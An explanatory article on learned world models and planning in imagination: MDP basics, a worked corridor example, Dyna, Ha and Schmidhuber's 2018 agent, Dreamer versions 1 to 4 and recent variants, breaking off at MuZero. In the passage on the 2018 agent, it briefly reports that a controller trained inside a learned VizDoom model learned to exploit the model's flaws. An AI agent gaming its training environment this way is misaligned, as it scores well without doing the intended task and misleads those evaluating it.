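# Learned world models and planning in imagination

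## What is a learned world model, and what is planning in imagination?

A learned world model, usually a neural network, predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. It learns to do this from recorded experience rather than following rules written by a programmer. An agent can use the model to try out actions before taking them for real, or to practise for thousands of steps without using the real robot or vehicle. Both uses are called planning in imagination. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its main attraction is that a computer can generate predicted interaction cheaply and in large amounts, while real interaction can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

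The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that minds work with small-scale models of reality, and neural-network versions date from around 1990. Agents that plan with such models now play board games and control robots. Researchers still disagree about how much of the agents' success comes from the imagined futures, and whether producing and using them amounts to thinking.

### Agents, environments and rewards

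Reinforcement learning separates an agent, which chooses actions, from an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. For a robot, the environment normally includes its own motors. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to the future. The agent takes an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, a single number that scores the step. The reward defines the task. A designer who wants an agent to leave a maze might give +1 at the exit and zero everywhere else.

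The standard formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ, and the transition probabilities

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

which give the chance of each possible next state after a given state and action. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the current state and action suffice for the prediction, and the earlier history adds nothing to it.

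The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

A policy, π(a | s), is the rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. The value function of a policy estimates the return to expect from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on:

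V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], with actions from π.

Reward and value can come apart. A doorway that pays nothing may have a high value because it leads to a room that pays well. And since the return at one step equals the reward plus γ times the return at the next, values must satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows s. Many learning methods consist of nudging the estimates, over and over, until this equation roughly holds.

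Most agents never see the state itself, only an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, which may leave out the speed of a ball or the contents of the next room. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats this partially observable case as the general one. The agent then has to act on its whole history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), so its policy becomes π(a | hₜ). In practice, a neural network compresses the history into a latent state, a vector of numbers that the agent uses in place of the raw images or text.

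### Learning with a model and without one

A model-free agent learns a policy or value function directly from experience. Its value estimates carry information about distant rewards, so it can act with foresight, but it cannot compute what would happen if it took a given action. A model-based agent also learns a model that approximates the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, and uses it to calculate what would follow from possible actions. It usually learns more from limited experience, but errors in the model add errors to its calculations.

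The basic unit of those calculations is the rollout, a sequence of steps produced by applying actions one after another, in the real environment or in a model. An imagined rollout is one produced in a model. Usage varies, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls real ones "trajectories".

An agent can plan in imagination at two different times. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model to choose each action, usually discards the results, and starts again from the next state. This suits a chess program, which may have minutes for a move, and it concentrates all the computation on the current position. In background planning, the agent runs the model during training to improve a policy, which later acts without using the model. This is better for a robot that must react within milliseconds. Many systems combine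 the two.

### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose an agent stands in the first of three cells in a row and can go left or right. To the left of cell 1 is a side door with a small prize behind it. Beyond cell 3 is a far door with a larger one. Going through either door ends the episode. From earlier wandering the agent has learned this table:

| Cell | Action | Predicted next cell | Predicted reward |
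|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | side door (end) | 5 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | far door (end) | 10 |

The table is the world model. With γ = 0.9, the agent imagines two rollouts from cell 1. In the first, it goes left and finishes with a return of 5. In the second, it goes right three times, with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent therefore steps right, without having tried either route. The choice depends on the discount factor as well as the model. With γ = 0.5, the return from going right is only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent goes left. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.71.

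That was decision-time planning. Background planning gets the same answer by computing a value for each cell, which is fastest when it works backwards from the far end. Cell 3 is worth 10. Cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cell 1 is worth the larger of 5 (left) and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 (right). The agent stores "go right" for every cell and no longer needs the table. Values can also shorten an imagined rollout. An agent limited to two imagined steps stops in cell 3 and adds that cell's discounted value, 0.81 × 10, which again gives 8.1.

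A model-free agent that applies the same one-step rule to real experience has to walk more. The first time it leaves by the far door, only its estimate for cell 3 changes. That change carries over to the estimate for cell 2 on the second trip, and to the estimate for cell 1, where the agent has to choose, only on the third.

Another advantage of the table, which Oh stresses, is that it keeps knowledge of how the world works separate from the decision about what to do. If the prize behind the side door rises from 5 to 9, the agent changes one entry, repeats the arithmetic and now goes left. The weakness is that the agent does the arithmetic without checking the corridor. If someone has locked the far door, the table still predicts 10 and the agent still goes right.

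A table with six rows is enough for a corridor, but no table could list every possible camera image, so neural networks are used instead. In the general design that Oh describes, an encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, a recurrent component carries memory from step to step, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state. A decoder can turn latent states back into images. An imagined rollout starts from the last real observation. After that, there are no new observations to encode, so the dynamics network works from its own predictions.

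### Dyna and the recurrent models of 1990

Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, introduced Dyna, the classic form of background planning, in the 1990 paper *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. Dyna combines trial-and-error learning and planning in a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of it.

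Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a short inner loop. The system first decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. It takes a state (the current one, if the experience is real), chooses an action with its policy, and obtains the next state and reward from the world or from the model. If the experience is real, the system also uses it to correct the model. It then updates the same value function and policy by the same rule for both kinds of experience. It moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), and strengthens or weakens its tendency to take that action in that state according to the size and sign of the error.

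Sutton tried this on a six-by-nine grid maze with barriers, with a reward of +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. He set the number of hypothetical steps for each real one to 0, 10 or 100, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 100, the system had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, the path shortened much more slowly. Planning sped up learning for the same reason as in the corridor. Midway through its second trip, the system without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, while the system with planning had already worked out moves for a large part of the maze. Sutton acknowledged that the test was limited, since the maze was tiny, the system could see its exact location, and tables held everything it learned. The experiment still isolates the effect of planning well, because only the amount of imagined practice changed.

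He then tested three versions of Dyna, each taking ten hypothetical steps per real one, in a maze that changed partway through. In one test he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original version collected almost no further reward. Two newer versions, which store a value for each pair of state and action, found the detour after about 800 steps. In the other test he left the familiar long route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one version ever found it. That version gave each action a bonus that grew in proportion to the square root of the time since the system had last tried it. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward while the maze stayed the same.

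The two tests expose different kinds of error. If the model still contains a path that is now blocked, the agent follows it to the barrier and can learn there that the path is gone. But when a new shortcut is missing from the model, the agent keeps taking the old route and never sees the evidence that would correct the error, and more planning only confirms that route.

In the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber, at the Technical University of Munich, worked on agents that cannot see the full state. His paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* used two recurrent networks, which have internal loops that give them a memory. The model network predicted the agent's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that reported the reward. The controller network chose the agent's actions in the real environment. Schmidhuber used the model mainly for its derivatives,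 rather than to generate extra practice as Sutton did. These derivatives estimated how a small change in each of the controller's weights would change future pain and pleasure, and the training procedure then adjusted the weights to reduce pain and increase pleasure.

His results were modest. On a small memory task, 20 of 30 runs reached an acceptable solution in under a million steps. In balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best results came when he replaced the learned model with the exact equations of motion. Balancing time then rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 in some trials. Schmidhuber also described a failure he called deadlock, in which a flaw in the model makes the controller settle on one action, so the model gets no data on the alternatives that would reveal the flaw. This is Sutton's shortcut problem in another setting. Like Sutton, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding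 exploration, in his case by giving the controller extra reward wherever the model's predictions fail.

*Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990), from the same conference, is an early example of planning at the moment of choice. One network proposes a plan, and the agent improves it before acting, by gradient descent through a chain of learned world models. The field returned to these ideas in 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated from what its own networks had learned, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *World Models*.

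The terminology has changed more than the idea. Sutton wrote of "hypothetical" experience, while later researchers write of "imagined" rollouts and of agents that learn in a "dream". All of these terms refer to data that come from a model instead of the environment. Schmidhuber's pain unit was an input that carried a number, and nobody took its name as evidence of suffering. Likewise, the words "dream" and "imagination" are not evidence about whether an agent has a mind.

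### What "world model" means now

The term "world model" has spread well beyond this tradition. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from the company World Labs, sorts current systems by their output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce a faithful state of the world that software can compute on, and planners produce actions. In reinforcement learning terms, a planner is a policy, or a policy with a model inside it.

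In the older sense, a world model is an action-conditioned predictor, and the corridor table is a small example. Zidan and colleagues give the narrow definition common in model-based reinforcement learning, a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Zhu prefers a much broader definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

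Video generators are a borderline case. A generator that has learned only from watching can predict what usually comes next, p(next observation | history). To choose between left and right, an agent needs to predict what would follow each action, p(next observation | history, action). A passive predictor can't supply this because it averages over whatever the people or machines in its training videos happened to do. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a system as a world model merely because its videos look plausible, since a prediction that ignores the robot's action is of little help in controlling the robot. Some generators do respond to input. Google's Genie 3 produces video frames in real time as a user steers, but World Labs lists it as a renderer because its frames show what a viewer would see without any explicit three-dimensional structure behind them.

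The term "world model" can also refer to a representation inside a network that nobody built as a simulator. Researchers ask, for example, whether a language model that has learned to play the board game Othello holds a coherent representation of the board. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) suggested that such models learn "bags of heuristics" instead. Its best example was a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT had trained to give directions in Manhattan. The directions were almost perfect, but the model had not formed a consistent street map, and its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The case shows that accurate output is weak evidence of a coherent internal map, though one navigation model cannot settle the question for language models in general. Oh calls these internal representations implicit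 world models and contrasts them with explicit ones, which an agent can run forward.

From here on, "world model" means a learned predictor of how an environment responds to actions, including rewards where the agent needs them. The predictor may work with images, text or latent states, and it may leave out anything that does not affect the agent's choices. A video generator counts if its predictions depend on actions it takes as input, and a language model counts when an agent uses it to predict the result of an action. A representation inside a network does not count by itself, because an agent cannot plan with it until something feeds it candidate actions and reads out the results.

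## How does an agent learn to act inside its own world model?

In background planning, a policy improves by acting inside the model. Sutton's Dyna used tables to do this in a small maze. An agent that works from camera images needs neural networks instead of tables. Ha and Schmidhuber built an influential early version in 2018, and four generations of the Dreamer agent have developed the approach since.

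### A driver with 867 parameters

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber split their agent into three networks and trained them one after another. They tested it on a top-down racing game that generates a new track for every attempt and rewards the driver for covering more of the road in less time. They first recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent acting at random.

The vision network, V, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each 64-by-64 colour frame into a vector z of 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs an approximation of the frame from z. Training reduces the difference between the original frame and the reconstruction, so z has to encode most of what is visible.

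The memory network, M, is a recurrent network that predicts the next z. It carries a hidden state h of 256 numbers from step to step and estimates

p(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ).

M outputs a mixture of five Gaussians (bell curves), each with its own centre, width and weight, and the agent can draw a sample from the mixture. This helps when more than one future is possible, because the mixture can give each outcome its own probability. If a monster in a game may either shoot or stand still, a network that can only make a single prediction tends to predict the average of the two, which never happens.

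The controller, C, picks the action with a single linear formula:

aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b.

The controller, C, has 288 inputs, 32 from the vision model V and 256 from the memory model M, and three outputs, for steering, acceleration and braking. It has 867 parameters (864 weights and three offsets), against about 4.3 million in V and 422,000 in M. Because C is so small, Ha and Schmidhuber could train it with an evolution strategy, which uses only the final score of each drive. In every generation, 64 candidate controllers drove 16 times each, and the algorithm sampled the next candidates near those that had scored well. After 1,800 generations, one controller averaged just over 900, the score at which the game counts as solved.

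With both V and M, the driver averaged 906 over 100 tracks. When C could read only z, the average fell to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Ha and Schmidhuber then added a hidden layer to this weaker driver's controller, bringing it to 1,443 parameters, but it still reached only 788, so the bigger controller did not make up for the loss of M.

The experiment shows that a learned predictor is useful, but C did not learn in imagination. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved it in the real game, and they remark that it does not need to plan ahead or roll out hypothetical futures while driving. It reads h, which contains M's information about what is likely to come next. Some of the benefit may come from memory rather than prediction, since a single frame cannot show how fast a car is moving. They trained a controller entirely inside the model only in their other experiment, which used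 the shooting game VizDoom, and that controller also learned to exploit the model's flaws.

Random play provided enough data for these simple games. In harder games, an agent must learn some skill before it can reach most of the environment. For these, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts, stores what happens, retrains the model and improves the controller. Dreamer is built around such a loop.

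### Dreamer's world model

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of Dreamer. The agent repeatedly trains a world model on its stored experience, trains a policy and a value function on imagined rollouts, and acts in the real environment to collect more experience. The Dreamer papers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic.

The world model in the first three versions is a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state consists of a memory h, which the network computes deterministically from the past, and a sample z, which represents what the past alone could not determine. The components below follow *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), which describes version 3. The sign ~ means "sampled from".

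| Component | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | updates the memory |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ given hₜ, oₜ) | infers z with the help of the new observation |
| Dynamics predictor | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ given hₜ) | predicts z without the observation |
| Reward predictor | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ given hₜ, zₜ) | predicts the reward |
| Continue predictor | ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ given hₜ, zₜ) | predicts whether the episode goes on |
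| Decoder | ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ given hₜ, zₜ) | rebuilds the observation |

When a robot has just pushed open a door, its memory h holds the rooms it has passed and the push on the handle. The dynamics predictor uses h to assign probabilities to what lies behind the door. The encoder also receives the new camera image, so its estimate can be much more definite. The dynamics predictor learns to match the encoder during training and replaces it during imagination.

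All the components train together on recorded sequences. At each time step, the loss that training reduces is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep.

The prediction loss is

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

It is small when the latent state makes the actual observation, reward and continuation flag probable. The flag cₜ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends. The other two losses compare the encoder's distribution q with the dynamics predictor's distribution p:

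L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", means that its contents are treated as fixed when gradients are computed. L_dyn therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder's latent states, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easier to predict. Because L_rep has a smaller weight, training closes the gap mostly by adjusting the predictor.

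The model could make latent states easy to predict by leaving all information out of them. Two features of the loss discourage this. The model must still reconstruct the observation from the latent state, and the "max" switches off the KL terms once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training can focus on prediction.

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tested how much image reconstruction matters to version 2 on 55 Atari games. When they stopped the image loss from shaping the latent states, scores fell on 51 games. When they did the same with the reward loss, scores fell on 22 and rose on 15. Most of what the model learned about these games therefore came from predicting images. Relying on image prediction is a weakness when something small decides the game. Version 2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and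 colleagues suspect this is because the ball fills a single pixel, so a model can reconstruct the screen almost perfectly without it.

### Learning from imagined rollouts

Dreamer trains its actor on imagined rollouts, each starting from a latent state taken from stored experience. At each step, the actor samples an action, the sequence model updates h, the dynamics predictor samples the next z, and the other predictors supply a reward and a continuation flag. The rollout stops after 15 or 16 steps. The rollouts are short, but they start from many moments in past episodes, so together they can cover situations from the beginning of a task to its end.

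This stage does not use the decoder. Because it did not have to generate images, DreamerV2 could run 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor. In one Atari training run, its policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, nearly 10,000 times the number of real inputs (50 million).

A rollout of 16 steps may end long before a reward arrives. The critic covers the rest by estimating the return from the last imagined state onwards. Dreamer combines imagined rewards and critic estimates in a λ-return (lambda-return), which it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

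Gλₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λGλₜ₊₁], with Gλ_T = v_T at the last step T.

Here vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the target depends on the imagined rollout. With λ = 0, the target uses one imagined reward and then the critic's estimate, while with λ = 1 it uses every imagined reward and the critic's estimate only at the end of the rollout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule with a short program for it.

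The corridor from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the agent imagines going right from cell 1 to cell 2 and then to cell 3, where the rollout stops. The critic already values cell 3 correctly at 10 but still puts cell 2 at 4, when the right figure is 9. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the calculation runs backwards:

- Cell 3: Gλ = 10.
- Cell 2: Gλ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10) = 9.
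- Cell 1: Gλ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 9) ≈ 7.9.

The exact value of going right is 8.1, so the target is nearly correct after one imagined rollout. Going right now looks better than the 5 behind the side door. With λ = 0, the target for cell 1 would have been 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the agent would have preferred the side door. Version 2 uses λ = 0.95. A high λ lets distant rewards quickly affect the targets for earlier states, but it also makes those targets depend more on a long chain of model predictions.

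The critic then adjusts its estimates towards these targets. The versions of Dreamer differ in how they train the actor. Version 1 uses the fact that neural networks compute every step of an imagined rollout. The return depends on the predicted rewards and values, which depend on the latent states, which in turn depend on the actions. Dreamer can therefore calculate how a small change in each action would change the return, and adjust the actor to increase it. Schmidhuber used a model's derivatives in much the same way in 1990.

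Version 3 uses a method called Reinforce, which needs no derivatives through the model. At each imagined step, training increases the quantity

[(Gλₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)] · ln π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + η · H[π].

The difference Gλₜ − vₜ is positive when the sampled action led to a better return than the critic predicted. The update makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by S, the spread of recent returns from the 5th to the 95th percentile, prevents enormous updates in games with scores in the thousands. The "max" leaves small returns as they are, which avoids magnifying noise when rewards are rare. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and including it with a small weight, η = 0.0003, maintains some exploration.

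The world model stays fixed during these updates, so the actor can only learn to collect the rewards the model predicts. It cannot change the model to predict more of them.

Once trained, the actor no longer needs imagined futures to choose an action, because its weights store what it learned from them. At each step in the real environment, Dreamer encodes the latest observation, updates its memory and samples an action from the actor. Hafner and colleagues state that it does this "without lookahead", meaning that it generates no rollouts and compares no alternative futures.

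An earlier agent, PlaNet, used the same kind of recurrent state-space model as Dreamer but searched for good actions each time it had to act. In the comparison by Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million steps, and PlaNet averaged 332. PlaNet counted only the rewards within its planning horizon, while Dreamer's critic estimated the rewards beyond it, so the gap does not isolate the effect of when the planning happens. A version of Dreamer without a critic was also much more sensitive to the length of its rollouts.

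### From version 1 to version 3

Version 1 handled only continuous control, such as setting the forces in the joints of a simulated robot. It averaged 823 after 5 million steps, while D4PG, the best model-free agent in the study, averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

Version 2 brought the method to Atari. Its main change was to make z, the random part of the latent state, a set of 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each, instead of Gaussian numbers. The categorical variables did better on 42 of the 55 games and worse on eight. Hafner and colleagues did not know why, though they suggested that categories suit abrupt changes, such as when the agent enters a new room or a defeated enemy disappears. They also introduced KL balancing, the unequal treatment of encoder and dynamics predictor described above, which helped on 44 games. With these changes, an agent trained for ten days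 on one graphics processor surpassed human-level performance on the benchmark by the usual measure, the median score relative to a professional player.

DreamerV2 relied less on derivatives through the model. Reinforce worked much better on Atari, but derivatives through the model still worked better for continuous control. DreamerV3 was the first version to use Reinforce for both.

Version 3 was an attempt to make one set of settings work everywhere. Rewards in one task may be a thousand times larger than in another, and a learning rule tuned for one scale can fail on the other. For vector inputs, version 3 therefore compresses numbers with the function

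symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1),

which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and turns 1,000 into about 6.9. For rewards and returns, the network outputs probabilities over a row of bins whose spacing grows exponentially, and the prediction is their weighted average. The scaling of returns by S in the actor update serves the same purpose. With fixed settings, Dreamer outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in all eight groups of tests, more than 150 tasks in total. It did not win every comparison. On Atari with only two hours of play, EfficientZero, which searches a tree of possible futures, kept the best result.

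Dreamer's best-known test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated three-dimensional world. A player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep for diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Dreamer learned without human demonstrations but received a reward for each of 12 items along the way. It found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, while none of the model-free algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested found any. According to the project page of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time.

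The test made some things easier than they are for a human player. The agent could craft an item with a single command, and the researchers made blocks break faster because a policy that samples its actions at random would rarely hold a button down for hundreds of steps. Each run also gave the agent about 1,400 hours of practice.

### Dreamer 4: practice without playing

Mistakes of that kind are harmless in a game, but a half-trained robot can damage itself or hurt someone. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore tested Dreamer 4 on offline learning. It had to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. OpenAI had collected the recordings from paid players, and they contain the screen, the mouse and keyboard actions, and events such as the making of a tool.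 The policy receives only the screen image and acts through the mouse and keyboard, including for crafting.

Dreamer 4 learns offline, so it cannot discover its model's errors by acting in the real environment, as Sutton's agent could. Its model has to become accurate enough from the recordings alone. Hafner and colleagues judged the recurrent model of version 3 too hard to scale to such varied data and replaced it with two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One is a tokenizer with 400 million parameters, and the other is a dynamics model with 1.6 billion.

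The tokenizer does the job of V in the 2018 agent. It cuts each frame into 960 patches and compresses them from some 690,000 colour values to 256 vectors of 32 numbers each, about 8,200 numbers in total. During training, Hafner and colleagues hide a random share of the patches, from none to 90%, and the network has to reconstruct the complete frame. They found that this made the dynamics model's videos more spatially consistent. The tokenizer uses only present and past frames, so it can process a game as it happens. It stays fixed once the dynamics model starts training.

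The dynamics model does the job of M. It reads a sequence of compressed frames and actions, up to 192 frames or 9.6 seconds long, and generates the next compressed frame. It does so by removing noise, as image generators do. Training mixes a clean frame z₁ with random noise z₀,

z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁,

and the network learns to recover z₁. The signal level τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean frame). Each frame in a training sequence gets its own level, which lets it serve both as something to restore and as context for later frames.

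World models that generate frames from noise typically need 64 or more passes through the network per frame, which is too slow for an agent to practice in them at large scale. Dreamer 4 needs only four because it is trained with a method called shortcut forcing. The network receives the desired size of each denoising step as an extra input. It learns the smallest steps from real frames, and it learns each larger step by matching the result of two steps half that size. Repeating this doubling teaches the network to take large steps in a single pass.

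To generate a frame in four steps, the model starts from pure noise and estimates the clean frame from the context and the latest action. It then moves the noisy frame a quarter of the way towards that estimate. Before each remaining step it makes a new estimate, and it moves the frame a third of the remaining distance, then half, then all of it. The model predicts the clean frame directly, partly to stop small errors from building up over long rollouts.

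Hafner and colleagues trained each version of the model for 48 hours and compared the results. A standard model with 64 steps produced 0.8 frames per second. Cutting the steps to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but increased the Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of how far generated videos depart from real ones, from 306 to 875. Training for shortcuts brought the distance back down to 329 at the same speed. Further changes to the loss and architecture reduced the distance to 57 and raised the speed to 21 frames per second on one processor, slightly faster than Minecraft itself runs.

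A person also played inside Dreamer 4's world model, attempting tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14 of 16. In the best earlier Minecraft model, the player completed only five, because the model tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model still retains no information from more than 9.6 seconds ago, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes blur or change.

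Hafner and colleagues also tested how much action data the model needs to predict the results of actions. They trained it on all the videos but supplied the matching actions for only 100 hours of them. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that a complete set of actions brings. In another test, the model had actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape and had videos alone for two other regions that look very different. The corresponding figures in those regions were 76% and 80%. A model can apparently learn most of how a world looks and changes from video alone, and needs only a small amount of data labelled with actions to connect that knowledge to the controls.

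### Three training phases

The first phase trains the tokenizer and then the dynamics model on the recordings. After this phase, the system can predict the result of an action, but it doesn't yet have a policy.

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add one of 20 tasks to the input, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft a stone pickaxe". They also add outputs that predict the human player's next actions and the reward for completing the task. Dreamer 4 gets its first policy from behaviour cloning, which means learning to reproduce recorded actions.

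Two precautions protect the world model in this phase. First, the parts of the transformer that predict frames have no access to the task. Otherwise the model might predict that iron will appear because the task is to mine iron, whatever the agent does. Second, the dynamics model learns only from an unselected sample of recordings, while the policy learns from recordings selected because players complete a task in them. Hafner and colleagues wanted to avoid "optimistic generations", and a model trained on too many successes could well predict success too often.

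The third phase is the practice in imagination. Rollouts start from moments in the recordings. The policy chooses actions, the dynamics model generates the frames, and the reward predictor scores them. The transformer no longer changes, and only the policy and a new value function learn. The value function learns from λ-returns, as in the earlier versions, while the policy minimises a new loss:

L = (1 − α) · mean over D⁻ of ln π(a | s) − α · mean over D⁺ of ln π(a | s) + β · mean of KL[π ‖ π_prior].

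D⁺ contains the imagined steps whose λ-return was at least as high as the value function predicted, and D⁻ contains the rest. The loss makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. It ignores how far the return was from the prediction, so a task with large returns cannot outweigh the others. With α = 0.5, the two groups count equally. The last term, weighted by β = 0.3, penalises the policy for moving away from π_prior, a fixed copy of the cloned policy. This keeps the imagined actions close to what people did in the recordings, where the model has data to support its predictions.

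The finished agent's transformer processes frames from the game, and the policy picks an action from the result. As in version 3, the agent acts without generating future frames.

### What imagination added to imitation

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real game over 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a random world with an empty starting inventory. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds without any practice in the real game. OpenAI's earlier offline agent, trained on 270,000 hours of video, never made even a wooden pickaxe.

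To isolate the effect of the third phase, they also tested the policy from the end of the second, which is built on the same world model but has learned only by cloning.

| Item | Cloning only, success | With imagination training, success | Cloning only, minutes | With imagination training, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% | 8.9 | 6.7 |
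| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% | – | 20.7 |

The times are averages over successful episodes. Up to the stone pickaxe, imagination training made the agent faster but hardly more successful, since the cloned policy already succeeded at these steps. Success rates improved more at later steps. Of the cloned policy's episodes that reached iron ore, roughly 27% went on to an iron pickaxe, and imagination training raised this to about 43%. The diamond result is more striking but less reliable, because the agent obtained diamonds in only seven episodes after imagination training, and the cloned policy in none.

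The world model also helped before any practice in imagination. A policy cloned from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for one that started from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and 16.9% for one that started from Dreamer 4's world model. Learning to predict video had evidently produced internal representations that were useful for acting. The comparison with the policy cloned from scratch is somewhat uneven, because that policy learned only from the selected recordings, while the world model learned from all of them. Even so, much of Dreamer 4's advantage over plain imitation was in place before the third phase began.

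During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 instructions for getting from an empty inventory to a diamond, starting with ten logs and ending with the final search. It did not work out these stages itself. The task-conditioned cloned policies followed the same sequence. Imagination training improved how the agent carried out each stage. Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of such intermediate goals to future work.

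### Variants from 2026

Later work has changed individual parts of Dreamer. Dreamer learns a distribution of latent states but samples only one for each imagined rollout. The variant in Wong's *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) follows many latent states in parallel and can keep incompatible futures separate. On a simulated game of tag, it scored 4.5% higher than standard Dreamer and its returns varied 28% less, a modest gain in a single small environment. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains the model to predict its own internal representations instead of reconstructing images, which could help with cases like the one-pixel ball.

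*DreamTest* (2026) instead adapts the recurrent state-space model to test a trained agent. Given a possible configuration of the environment, the model generates an episode, including the agent's likely actions, and predicts whether the agent would fail. A tester can then search for dangerous configurations without running each one in the real environment.

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies model-based learning at test time, when a Dreamer policy would normally act without learning. The experiments cover Dreamer 3 and two related models that replace its recurrent network, one with a transformer and the other with a structured state-space model, which is designed for long sequences.

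## How does MuZero plan without predicting what it will see?

Dreamer's world model learns largely by reconstructing images, and its finished policy acts without looking ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead searches through imagined futures before every move. For each one, its model predicts only the reward, the value, and which actions look promising next, so it never has to predict an image or a board position.

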